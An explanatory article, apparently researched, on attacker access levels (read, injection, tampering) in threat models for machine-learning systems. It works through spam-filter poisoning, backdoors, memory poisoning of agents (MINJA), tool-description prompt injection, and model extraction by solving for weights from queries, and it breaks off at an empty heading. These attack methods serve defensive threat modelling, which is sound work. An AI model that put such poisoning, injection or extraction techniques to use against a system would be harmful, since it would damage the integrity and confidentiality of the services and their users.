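# Read, injection and tampering access in threat models for machine-learning systems

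## What do read, injection and tampering access mean?

In computer security, a threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and engineers judge a system's security against it. In a machine-learning system, much of what an attacker can do depends on their access to data. An attacker with read access can observe some of the system's data without changing it. An attacker with injection access can add new data, and one with tampering access can change, replace or remove existing data. Injection and tampering access together make up write access. This three-way wording comes from Nodari's (2023) master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, which is about attacking software agents that learn by trial and error.

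The underlying distinction is older than machine learning. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an active attack as one that attempts to alter a system, its resources, its data or its operations. IADC Lexicon's *Passive Attack* entry defines a passive attack as an attempt to learn or use information without trying to alter anything. A passive attack needs read access. Nodari's wording splits active access into injection and tampering, which is useful because people who can add a record to a system often can't alter existing ones.

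### A machine-learning system as a chain of data

In a conventional program, a developer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, an algorithm infers the rules from large amounts of data, and developers shape them only indirectly (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, *Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025). Someone who can alter the data can therefore alter the rules without changing any code.

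People or sensors collect raw data, and a training algorithm uses it to set the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the model is in use, it computes outputs from new inputs, and a person or another program acts on those outputs. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes these later steps in a self-driving car, where a camera captures an image, software converts it to pixels, the model outputs "stop sign", and the car stops. An attacker might interfere with how the image is collected, corrupt the model, or alter the output before it reaches the brakes.

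To security engineers, an asset is anything along this chain that an attacker may have access to. Training data, weights, inputs and outputs are obvious examples. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel also include the confidence scores attached to an output and the results of a developer's own tests, which show an attacker where the model fails.

A spam filter is a simple example that contains every link of the chain. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that an organisation retrains periodically, for example weekly, on the mail its users receive. Suppose a mail provider does this and uses its users' reports to label each message as spam or legitimate. The training data is the archive of labelled mail. The trained model is a table with a score for every word. A new message is the input, the verdict (spam,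 unsure or legitimate) is the output, and the action is to file the message in one folder or another.

The scoring rule is simple enough to write out. If the archive holds S spam messages, of which s contain a given word, and H legitimate messages, of which h contain it, then

score = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

Words with scores near 1 are typical of spam, and words with scores near 0 are typical of legitimate mail. SpamBayes smooths these scores, then combines the scores of a message's most significant words to classify the message.

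### Goal, knowledge and capability

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as the conditions under which a defence is meant to be secure, together with the exact guarantees it offers. They insist on one because, unless someone specifies the attacker, the claim that a system is secure is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an unlimited attacker could flip bits in the weights. Their threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, the same three parts that Biggio and Roli (2017) use in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade.

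For the spam filter, the goal might be to get an advertisement into inboxes or to keep a message out of them. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a competitor's bid for a contract to go to the spam folder. Knowledge covers what the attacker has found out about the learning algorithm, the training data and the word scores. Capability covers what the attacker can do, which includes access.

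Read access is a way to gain knowledge, but an attacker can also have knowledge without it. For example, anyone can download SpamBayes and learn how it scores words without having any access to the provider's copy. An attacker with read access can continue to learn about the provider's filter after it is retrained and earlier knowledge is out of date.

### The three levels in the spam filter

An outsider with a mailbox at the provider has read access to the spam filter's verdicts, because they can see which messages it sends to the spam folder.

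The same outsider can send mail to the provider's other users. Some of it ends up in the archive and changes the filter's word scores at the next retraining. The outsider therefore has injection access to the training data, which can be powerful even when restricted. Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker who writes the body of each message but not its headers, and whose messages are always labeled "spam" in training. They filled these messages with words that occur in ordinary mail. Adding 101 of them to an archive of 10,000 made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter.

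Tampering requires getting at the archive itself. An intruder or a dishonest employee could relabel stored messages, edit them or delete them.

A small example shows how injection and tampering differ. Suppose the archive holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "tender" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.09. If an outsider sends 18 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.50 at the next retraining. If an intruder instead relabels 18 of the 20 legitimate messages as spam, it rises to 0.91. Both attacks affect 18 records, but relabelling raises the score more because it also removes most of the legitimate examples of the word, which injection leaves in place.

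An attacker's level of access depends on which asset is being considered. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammer groups reported masses of spam as "not spam". If each report is a new record, the spammers were injecting data into the pool of user feedback and didn't need access to stored mail. If a report overwrites a label that the provider has already stored, they were tampering with that label.

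### Access to a particular asset at a particular time

"An attacker with read access" is thus an incomplete description. It has to say what the attacker can read, and when. For the spam filter, the possibilities look like this:

| Asset | Read | Inject | Tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of labelled mail | Browse stored messages | Send mail that enters the archive | Relabel, edit or delete stored messages |
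| Table of word scores | Copy the table | Add a score for a word that had none | Change an existing score |
| Incoming mail | Watch other users' mail arrive | Send a new message | Alter someone else's message in transit |
| Verdicts | See where messages land | Forge a verdict for a message the filter never processed | Switch "spam" to "legitimate" before filing |

An attacker can have different kinds of access to different parts of a system, and no access to others. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a customer who queries a language model over the internet. The customer fully controls the inputs and sees every answer, but can only infer things about the weights. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on systems that look up documents before answering a question, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic to assume an attacker who can insert documents into the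 store but can't read or delete what it holds. If the store draws on public sites such as Wikipedia, the attacker only has to edit a page.

Attackers have more ways to inject content as AI systems take in more material from outside. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that an adversary may be able to influence prompts, uploaded documents, web pages, emails, ticket comments and logs, among other things, and argues that testers should document such influence as carefully as they document network access. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), even an external attacker with no access to the system can inject content into the information around it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) contrasts an insider who can read, inject or manipulate training and operational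 data with an outsider who can only use the query interface.

The type of access also depends on whether the asset in question is the whole or a part. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues imagine a dataset assembled from two sources, one that the attacker controls and one that the attacker cannot even inspect. The attacker can alter records in the first source if the changes will pass a manual check, but can only contribute material to the complete dataset without seeing the rest. A threat model may therefore describe the same attacker as having tampering access to the first source or injection access to the complete dataset.

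An attacker's access also depends on whether the model is being trained or has been deployed. Training normally requires only read access to the dataset, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe, so an organisation can prevent the training process from writing to it. An intruder who takes over that process could then corrupt the current run but not the stored data. A deployed system contains the weights but usually not the dataset, and the software that serves the model does not need to write to the weights.

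### White-box, black-box and the two periods of attack

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including its weights. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A gray-box attacker is anyone in between, such as someone who knows that the provider runs SpamBayes but has never seen the archive. Carlini and colleagues note that some black-box attackers receive probabilities while others receive only a verdict, and that some may submit only a limited number of queries. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker who knows what a classifier is for also knows roughly what kind of data went into it.

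Defenders often assume a white-box attacker, even where one is unlikely, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. This assumption does not imply that the attacker can change the model, since someone with a perfect copy of the weights may have no way to alter the copy in service.

The other common distinction is between training time and deployment time, after the model has gone into use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes poisoning as a training-time attack, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves as they want. At deployment time, the attacker can craft inputs that the model will misjudge or try to extract information from it. Nodari considers training-time access very hard to get because organisations train their models in isolated environments behind firewalls, but adds that this depends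 heavily on the organisation.

The separation between deployment-time and training-time access can fail without anyone breaching a firewall. A message that reaches the spam filter on Tuesday as an ordinary input becomes training data by the weekend, so an outsider who interacts only with the running service has training-time injection access, with a few days' delay. Papernot and colleagues conclude more generally that poisoning becomes easier when a system keeps learning from the environment in which it operates.

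### Watching and asking

Read access takes two forms, passive reading and query access. In passive reading, the attacker observes data that somebody else chose, such as another user's traffic or a log file. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an eavesdropper who has only recordings of network traffic. With query access, the attacker submits their own inputs and sees the outputs, so they can choose the inputs whose outputs would be most informative.

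It is debatable whether a query is a form of reading, since the attacker supplies data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat the customer's control over the inputs as a power to write. A workable rule is to count query access as reading only if the queries leave the system unchanged for everyone else. A spammer who mails drafts to a private mailbox to see which ones get through is reading if the filter does not train on those drafts. If the provider retrains on all the mail it receives, every test message is also an injection.

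The same thing happens with AI agents that keep a memory of past conversations. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker plants malicious records in an agent's memory using only queries. The attacker never accesses the memory store directly, because the agent's memory-update routine writes the records.

### Which kinds of harm follow

Security engineers traditionally sort harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct, and availability means that the service stays usable. In machine learning, Papernot and colleagues apply confidentiality to the model and its training data, and integrity and availability to the model's outputs. NIST prefers the term "privacy" to "confidentiality", and counts attacks that expose a model's weights or architecture as privacy attacks.

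Read access directly threatens confidentiality, while write access threatens integrity and availability, often through the same act. In the taxonomy that Nelson and colleagues use, spam that reaches the inbox is an integrity violation, and legitimate mail that ends up in the spam folder is an availability violation. An attacker can cause either by corrupting the training data.

Energy-latency attacks are another case where queries are hard to classify. NIST describes them as attacks that damage a model's availability and need only query access. By the rule above, such queries go beyond read access once they degrade the service for other users.

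### Two claims about attackers who can only read

Nodari writes in a thesis that read access may be enough for model extraction, which means building an exact or approximate copy of a model from what can be observed of it. Nodari also argues that attackers who can only read usually do little damage, because being limited to reading rules out most attacks and the rest tend to do little harm even when they succeed. Nodari thinks this is especially true of a black-box attacker who arrives after deployment.

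Nodari hedges both claims and does not test them. The thesis's experiments concern attacks that interfere with the events an agent detects in its surroundings, and Nodari discusses reading to explain why the attacker is given some write access. The claims are also somewhat at odds, because a model can be valuable intellectual property, as Papernot and colleagues note, and if read access is enough to copy one, an attacker can take it without changing anything in the system.

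## Is each level of access stronger than the one before?

Read, injection and tampering access appear to increase in strength, with each level including the abilities of those before it. Some machine-learning taxonomies rank them this way. If this ranking is right, anyone who can add data to a system can also read it, and a defender who has prepared for tampering has also prepared for reading and injection.

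An attacker who can change any record can usually also read and add records, so tampering is usually the strongest level of access. But neither read nor injection access is stronger than the other in general, because many people can add data to a collection they can't read, and others can read data they can't add to.

### Wiretaps and web servers

The idea that an attacker who writes is stronger than one who reads was already well developed in cryptography. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, studied messages encrypted with the recipient's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the recipient can decrypt. They compared a passive eavesdropper, who taps the line, with an active saboteur, who may also impersonate users and alter or replay messages. Public-key encryption usually stops the eavesdropper, but a saboteur can sometimes learn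 what a message says without breaking the encryption.

In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob her name and a secret M encrypted with his key, written E_B(M). Bob confirms receipt by encrypting M with the sender's key and sending it back. An eavesdropper sees both encrypted messages but can decrypt neither. A saboteur can copy E_B(M) and send it to Bob under their own name. Following the protocol, Bob decrypts M and returns it encrypted with the saboteur's key, so the saboteur can read it. Dolev and Yao prove that the protocol withstands any saboteur in their model if each message includes its sender's name inside the encrypted text.

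This attack needs both reading and injection, since the saboteur must obtain Alice's encrypted text before sending it. Dolev and Yao assume that the saboteur can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with anyone, and receive messages from anyone. Their analysis also lets the saboteur block a reply and substitute another, which is tampering. In *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, this attacker handles every message between honest users and can read, alter or redirect it, but needs the right key to decrypt it.

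In Dolev and Yao's model, each level of access is stronger than the one before because all the data travels over one network that the attacker controls, so an attacker who can write can also read. A machine-learning system keeps data in many places, and an attacker may be able to add data to one of them but read none of them.

Álvarez and Petrović (2002), in *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors*, distinguish four things an attacker can do to the data on a web server, but don't rank them. The attacker can read the data, modify it, delete it so that legitimate users can't retrieve it, or fabricate it by inserting counterfeit objects, such as new user accounts or database records. Fabricating is injection, while modifying and deleting are both tampering.

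They also don't count editing a web address, a cookie or a hidden form field on one's own computer as modifying, because the vast majority of web attacks involve such edits. Similarly, every customer of a machine-learning model controls their own inputs, so a taxonomy that counted this as tampering would put ordinary customers at the same level as an intruder who can alter the training data.

### How the ladder entered machine learning

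Papernot and colleagues describe access to some or all of the training data as the simplest and "arguably weakest" attack on training. An attacker who has the data can train a substitute model and test malicious inputs on it before sending them to the real system. To alter the real model, the attacker has to insert records into the training data (injection), change existing records (modification), or tamper with the learning algorithm, which Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption. They consider logic corruption very powerful and hard to defend against, because whoever controls the learning algorithm controls the model. They don't say whether injection or modification is stronger.

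Two years later, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, kept this sequence and defined the attacker's access at each step. In data injection, the attacker can add to the training set but has no access to the existing data or the algorithm. In data modification, the attacker has full access to the training data but still none to the algorithm. In logic corruption, the attacker can meddle with the algorithm. Chakraborty and colleagues repeat that reading the data is arguably the weakest attack, but by their definition an attacker who can inject data cannot read the existing data.

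Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, turned the sequence into an explicit ranking of what an attacker can do to data, from weak to strong: read, inject, modify and logically corrupt. They give no argument for this order. They also apply all four verbs to training data and input samples, so logic corruption, which had meant changing the algorithm, now means changing data.

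Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, define access as a function. It takes an asset and a person or program, and returns one of three values:

access(asset, entity) ∈ {none, read, write}

A user with write access to the file training.csv, for example, can modify or delete it. The function is useful because it requires the analyst to state access separately for each asset, but it has no value to represent someone who can add records but not change existing ones. Oddly, Tidjon and Khomh also give black-box attackers "none" for every asset the victim owns, although such attackers can query the model as legitimate customers and see its outputs. They explain elsewhere in the paper how attackers use queries like these to train an imitation of the model, so "none" includes people who can copy it.

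Nodari restores injection as a separate level. In the thesis's wording, an attacker may be able only to observe data, or "also" to introduce new data, or to modify existing data. The word "also" suggests that an attacker who can inject can read too. Injection can be defined that way, and it is then stronger than read access by definition. But the definition excludes an outsider who sends mail to a spam filter's users and never sees the archive.

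Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, do without a ranking. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, they list six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training samples.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters.
- Testing data control: altering inputs to the deployed model.
- Label limit: a restriction on whether the attacker controls the labels of training samples.
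- Source code control: changing the code of the learning algorithm.
- Query access: submitting inputs and receiving predictions.

NIST's 2025 report "Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations" lists four attacker capabilities for generative systems, which produce text or images: training data control, query access, model control and resource control. An attacker with resource control can modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while running.

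Neither list includes any form of reading except query access. Vassilev and colleagues treat reading as part of the attacker's knowledge, and note that access to the data, code or parameters may be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker can't modify them. They also merge inserting and modifying into a single capability, although the effects of the two can differ a good deal. In the spam filter, relabelling 18 messages changed a word's score much more than adding 18 did.

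Source code control is close to what Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption, and it is a reason to doubt that the highest level of access includes the others. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker might alter a third-party library, and that such libraries are often open source. Someone who slips a malicious change into a public library has great power over a victim's trained model, but may never see the training data and may have no way to edit the stored copy.

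### Nine capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a finer division of nine capabilities, with four for confidentiality, four for integrity and one for availability. They also specify which other capabilities an analyst should assume an attacker has once a vulnerability has provided one. The table keeps their order, which they describe as strongest to weakest.

| Capability over an asset | What the attacker can do | What it implies |
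|---|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Modify any part, without constraints | Inspect, make limited changes, partially inspect, influence, indirectly inspect, contribute, withhold (by deleting) |
| Inspect | Read all of it | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Make limited changes | Modify a subset, or modify it only within constraints | Partially inspect, influence, indirectly inspect, contribute |
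| Partially inspect | Read a subset | Indirectly inspect |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system uses it or from another observable outcome | Nothing further |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the asset | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
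| Withhold | Prevent access to it | Nothing further |
| Monitor | See whether the system uses it, and how often | Nothing further |

If access is divided into read, injection and tampering, then monitoring and the three forms of inspecting are degrees of read access. Contributing is injection, and making limited or arbitrary changes is tampering. Influence fits none of the three types, because it usually comes from writing to some other asset.

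The last column shows that the levels don't form a single ranking from weakest to strongest. Inspect is second and contribute is seventh, but being able to read an entire dataset doesn't let an attacker add to it, and being able to contribute doesn't directly reveal other people's records. The levels form a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Arbitrary changes are at the top of two chains, one running down through limited changes to contributing and the other through inspection and partial inspection to indirect inspection.

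Suppose the mail provider gives an auditor a login that can open every message in the archive and do nothing else. The auditor could leak every user's correspondence, which an outsider with a mailbox can't do. But the outsider can shift the filter's word scores by sending mail, which the auditor's login doesn't allow. Which of them is stronger depends on what they want to achieve.

Some types of read access also can't be ranked against each other. Chakraborty and colleagues describe one black-box attacker who can obtain data like the training data but learns nothing else about the model, and another who can query the model but has no information about its training. Each can do something the other can't. They also describe a third attacker, who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs. This attacker is weaker than the second, because the second could submit the same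 inputs and see the same outputs.

Adding and removing data are another unranked pair, as a small extension of Nodari's thesis makes clear. In the systems Nodari studied, a detector repeatedly tells an agent which events have just happened. Nodari's "hallucination attack" replaces the reported set of events with any other set, and a "blinding attack" replaces it with a subset, so every blinding attack is also a hallucination attack. Now imagine a third attacker, who can add events to the report but can't remove any. If there are five possible events and the detector has reported two, then:

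- the attacker who can only remove events can deliver 2² = 4 different reports;
- the attacker who can only add events can deliver 2³ = 8;
- the attacker who can do both can deliver 2⁵ = 32.

The true report is the only one that both restricted attackers can deliver. Neither can deliver every report the other can, but the unrestricted attacker can deliver any report that either of them can.

Having more options doesn't make an attack easier to carry out. Nodari notes that an attacker who injects false events must know which ones will mislead the agent and when, which in practice requires detailed knowledge of the agent. Nodari chose blinding partly because an attacker can attempt it without that knowledge.

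### How far to trust the implications

The most questionable implication in the table is that anyone who can make arbitrary changes can also inspect. An operating system can let a program write to a file it isn't allowed to read, and a hardware fault can flip bits in a model's weights without revealing them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues deliberately made the implications conservative. An analyst assumes that a stronger capability includes the weaker ones, then rules out those that a particular system prevents. This is safer than relying on the analyst to think of each one, but the assumption that tampering includes reading may be false for a given system.

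The implications also apply to only one asset at a time, while an attack can spread from one asset to another. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the model trained on it, and one who can make arbitrary changes to an input can influence the output. The attacker's capability typically weakens at each step, but the attack may still do as much harm. In the attack on SpamBayes, the attacker could only add to the archive, but still made the filter useless to most of its users.

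Attackers can also turn a weak capability into a strong one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an attacker who measures how long a model takes to run. The running time is a side effect of the model's architecture, so at first the attacker can only indirectly inspect the architecture. By matching the timings to known designs, the attacker may work out the architecture itself, and can then inspect it. Programmers can prevent this step by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on what they want to hide. The table doesn't show this escalation, since it lists indirect inspection as implying nothing further.

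### The minimum an attack needs

A partial order is still useful for deciding which attacks are feasible. Each attack needs some minimum set of capabilities, and an attacker who has at least that set can carry it out. Let R be the minimum for a given attack and C the set of capabilities an attacker has, including the implied ones. The attack is feasible if

R ⊆ C

If a second attacker has a larger set C′ that contains C, then R ⊆ C ⊆ C′, so the attack is feasible for them too. This property, called monotonicity, means that extra capabilities never make a feasible attack infeasible, because the attacker doesn't have to use them. For example, an attacker who can add, edit and delete records can choose only to add them.

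To poison the spam filter, an attacker must at least be able to contribute to the archive. The outsider with a mailbox can do this, as can a dishonest employee who can make limited changes and an intruder who can make arbitrary ones. The auditor can't, even though inspect is five rows above contribute in the table. A defender who assumed that each level includes the ones below it would wrongly conclude that the auditor could poison the filter. An attack may also require access to more than one asset. A backdoor attack, which trains a model to misjudge inputs that carry a hidden trigger, requires the attacker to at least contribute to the training data and make limited changes to inputs.

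Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore apply the implications only to vulnerabilities. When a vulnerability gives an attacker a strong capability, the analyst adds the weaker ones it implies. For an attack, the analyst records the minimum capability required and adds no weaker ones, since they wouldn't be enough. An analyst can also easily record too strong a requirement. If the first known case of poisoning involved an intruder who rewrote the archive, an analyst might record "make arbitrary changes" as the requirement and overlook attackers who can only send mail.

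These minimums can fall over time. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that when researchers find a version of a known attack that requires weaker capabilities, they publish it as a new attack. A recorded minimum is therefore the least access that anyone has so far shown to be enough, and more attacks may become feasible for an attacker whose access stays the same.

Even if each level of access is stronger than the one before, a stronger attacker may use a different method. The outsider poisons the filter by writing emails, while the intruder would more likely insert rows into a database. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way because a stronger capability probably comes from a different weakness in the system.

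More people can carry out an attack that requires less access, so monotonicity doesn't imply that defenders should worry most about attacks that only a strong attacker can carry out. Nodari looked for attacks that required little of the attacker in order to find ones that posed as much risk as possible to real systems.

Nodari's argument that read-only attackers usually do little damage starts from the number of attacks open to them. Monotonicity supports part of this, because giving a read-only attacker write access as well never reduces the number of feasible attacks. But it can't be used to compare an attacker who can only read with one who can only inject, or to determine how much harm a feasible attack would do.

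### Tampering with a part, injecting into the whole

An attacker who can tamper with one source of a dataset may be able only to inject data into the whole. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a dataset with two sources. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from a source the attacker controls and 9,000 from a trusted archive. The attacker can make only limited changes to the 1,000, because staff look at each photograph when they label it. Even if the attacker alters all 1,000, from the company's point of view 1,000 new photographs have arrived and the other 9,000 are unchanged.

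Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues draw a general rule from cases like this: a capability over a component gives the attacker a capability over the whole, typically a weaker one. They apply the rule to language models that can use external tools. The model's prompt contains the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. An attacker who can rewrite a tool's description controls that text completely, but can't see the request and can only contribute to the full prompt. That may still be enough to take over the model's behaviour, because the model receives the attacker's instructions along with the user's.

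Elsewhere, the same paper treats arbitrary changes to some of the raw data as limited changes to the dataset, which is tampering rather than injection. The two descriptions are consistent if they refer to different times. An attacker who alters the 1,000 photographs before the company assembles its dataset is supplying new records, while one who alters them afterwards is changing a tenth of an existing dataset. If the company stores a checksum of each photograph when it assembles the dataset, it can detect later changes, but it can't use those checksums to detect photographs that were already corrupt on arrival because it has no earlier checksums to compare them with.

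The same act can sometimes be described as either injection or tampering. Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content they serve. A developer who downloads the dataset for the first time receives the attacker's pages along with the rest, as in injection. But the publisher compiled the list when the original pages were still there, so from the publisher's point of view the attacker has replaced existing records without changing the list.

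## Why is read access enough to copy a model?

Training algorithms learn from inputs paired with the right outputs. Each use of a finished model produces another such pair. An attacker who collects enough of them can train a second model to behave like the first without changing anything in the victim's system. For example, the outsider with a mailbox at the mail provider can save each message they receive along with the folder it arrived in, and train their own spam filter on these pairs.

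Model extraction is therefore a learning problem, and in some ways an easier one than the model's owner faced. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, learning theorists have long studied algorithms that can ask an imaginary oracle for the label of any input. For an extraction attacker, the model is that oracle. Its labels are never wrong, because the attacker wants to reproduce whatever the model outputs. The number of labels needed depends on how complicated the model is, and hardly at all on how much data the owner used. If a company trained a model with 100 weights on ten million labeled records, an attacker could copy it with about 100 queries.

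### Accurate, faithful and equivalent copies

"Copy" can mean several things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) rules out the most literal one, a network with identical weights. Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant called a bias, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons in a layer. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't tell these networks apart.

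Jagielski and colleagues define three goals that an attacker can realistically pursue. If O(x) is the victim's answer to an input x and Ô(x) is the copy's answer, then:

- A functionally equivalent copy has Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input.
- A high-fidelity copy agrees with the victim as often as possible on some range of inputs, such as ordinary photographs. The attacker maximises the probability that Ô(x) = O(x).
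- An accurate copy is right as often as possible. The attacker maximises the probability that Ô(x) = y, where y is the true answer.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) attacks an image classifier that gets only 52% of its test images right, and mentions another that scores 99.5% on the same benchmark. The second classifier is far more accurate, but it would be a poor copy of the first because the two can agree on at most 52.5% of the images.

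An attacker who wants to stop paying for a service, or to sell a competing one, needs an accurate copy. To test an attack on the copy before trying it on the victim, the attacker needs a copy that is faithful to the victim model's behavior.

Even a faithful copy may have quite different weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small networks that agreed with the victim networks on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 test inputs. One step of their method works out the sign of each neuron's weights. When they stopped using the victim's weights in that step, the recovered signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the victims. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has recovered the weights. Other steps relied on the victim's internals, so the experiments don't show how well an outsider would do.

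Making a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on almost all inputs. If each input feature can take p values and the network is 3k neurons wide, as few as 1/pᵏ of all inputs may give a nonzero output, and an attacker may need on the order of pᵏ queries to find them. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so a network 30 neurons wide could require about 10²⁴ queries. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but any efficient method for making equivalent copies has to assume that the victim model isn't one.

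### Solving for the weights

Tramèr and colleagues' simplest attack copies a logistic regression, a very common type of classifier. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a bias b, and converts the total to a score p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The score is the estimated probability that the input belongs to a given class. An attacker can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds:

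ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each input and its score give one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and a bias, so an attacker needs d + 1 equations.

Suppose a model has two features, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and submits three inputs:

| Input | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
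| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. A logistic regression, unlike a ReLU network, has only one set of weights that produces its scores, so the attacker now has the exact model.

Other inputs would work as well. Suppose the attacker submits nothing but finds a log of another customer's inputs, (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), with scores of 0.818, 0.971 and 0.378. The log-odds are about 1.5, 3.5 and −0.5, which give the same weights and bias. Passive reading is enough here unless the logged inputs all lie on one line. If the customer had sent only (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the attacker could work out the bias and the sum of the two weights, but not each weight.

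Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform at the time. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that sold predictions over the internet. On Amazon, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

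The equations relating a neural network's parameters (weights and biases) to its scores can't be solved directly, but an attacker can train a copy on the scores in the ordinary way. For a network with 2,225 parameters, a copy trained on 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.2% of test data, and one trained on 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%. Each query returned scores for five classes, so even 1,112 queries provided more equations than there were parameters.

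Equation-solving attacks also require the attacker to know the model's architecture, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an attacker who lacks this knowledge record one set of answers, fit several candidate models to it, and keep the one that best predicts answers held back for testing. They used this method to work out details that Amazon had left undocumented.

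### When it helps to choose the inputs

Scores carry so much information that almost any varied set of inputs is enough to copy the model. Labels carry much less. Biswas and colleagues note that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or one bit for a yes-or-no answer. If the attacker sees only labels, it matters a great deal which inputs those labels are for.

Suppose a lender's model accepts applicants whose rating, between 0 and 1, is above a hidden threshold. An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" wants to find the threshold to within 0.001. They first query 0.5. If the answer is "accept", the threshold is lower, so they query 0.25 next. Each query halves the interval that contains the threshold, and after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide. No other strategy could do much better, because each answer gives at most one bit of information and picking out one interval in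 a thousand takes about ten bits.

An attacker with a log of past decisions knows only that the threshold lies between the highest rejected rating and the lowest accepted one. If the log holds n ratings spread at random, this gap averages about 2/n. The attacker needs about 2,000 records for an average gap of 0.001, and about 4,700 to be 95% sure of a gap that small. Most records add nothing, because once the gap is down to 0.01, 99 out of every 100 new ratings fall outside it. A real log could be even less useful if it has no ratings near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and nobody with a rating between 0.4 and 0.6 ever applies, the attacker will never find it by watching.

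To reach a precision of ε, the attacker thus needs about log₂(1/ε) chosen queries, or some multiple of 1/ε random records.

How much an attacker gains by choosing queries depends on the model. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked logistic regressions that returned only labels, using an older method that searches for the boundary between the classes. It took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as they had needed with scores. They also trained a copy, queried the victim on the points the copy was least certain about, and retrained the copy on the answers. This took only 827 queries on average to match the victim on over 99% of inputs. But for neural networks, choosing queries this way was little better than choosing them at random. With labels alone, copying a neural network took 108,200 queries on average for 99.2% agreement on test data.

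In the worst case, an attacker who can only read a model's inputs and outputs may have no efficient way to copy it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 1993 paper by Blum and Rivest about an attacker who receives a fixed set of inputs and outputs and can't ask for more. Deciding whether any network of three neurons in two layers fits the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The result allows an adversary to pick the data and assumes neurons with a simple on-or-off output. It doesn't show that an ordinary log is useless, and engineers routinely train far larger networks on fixed datasets.

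### Does a query count as reading?

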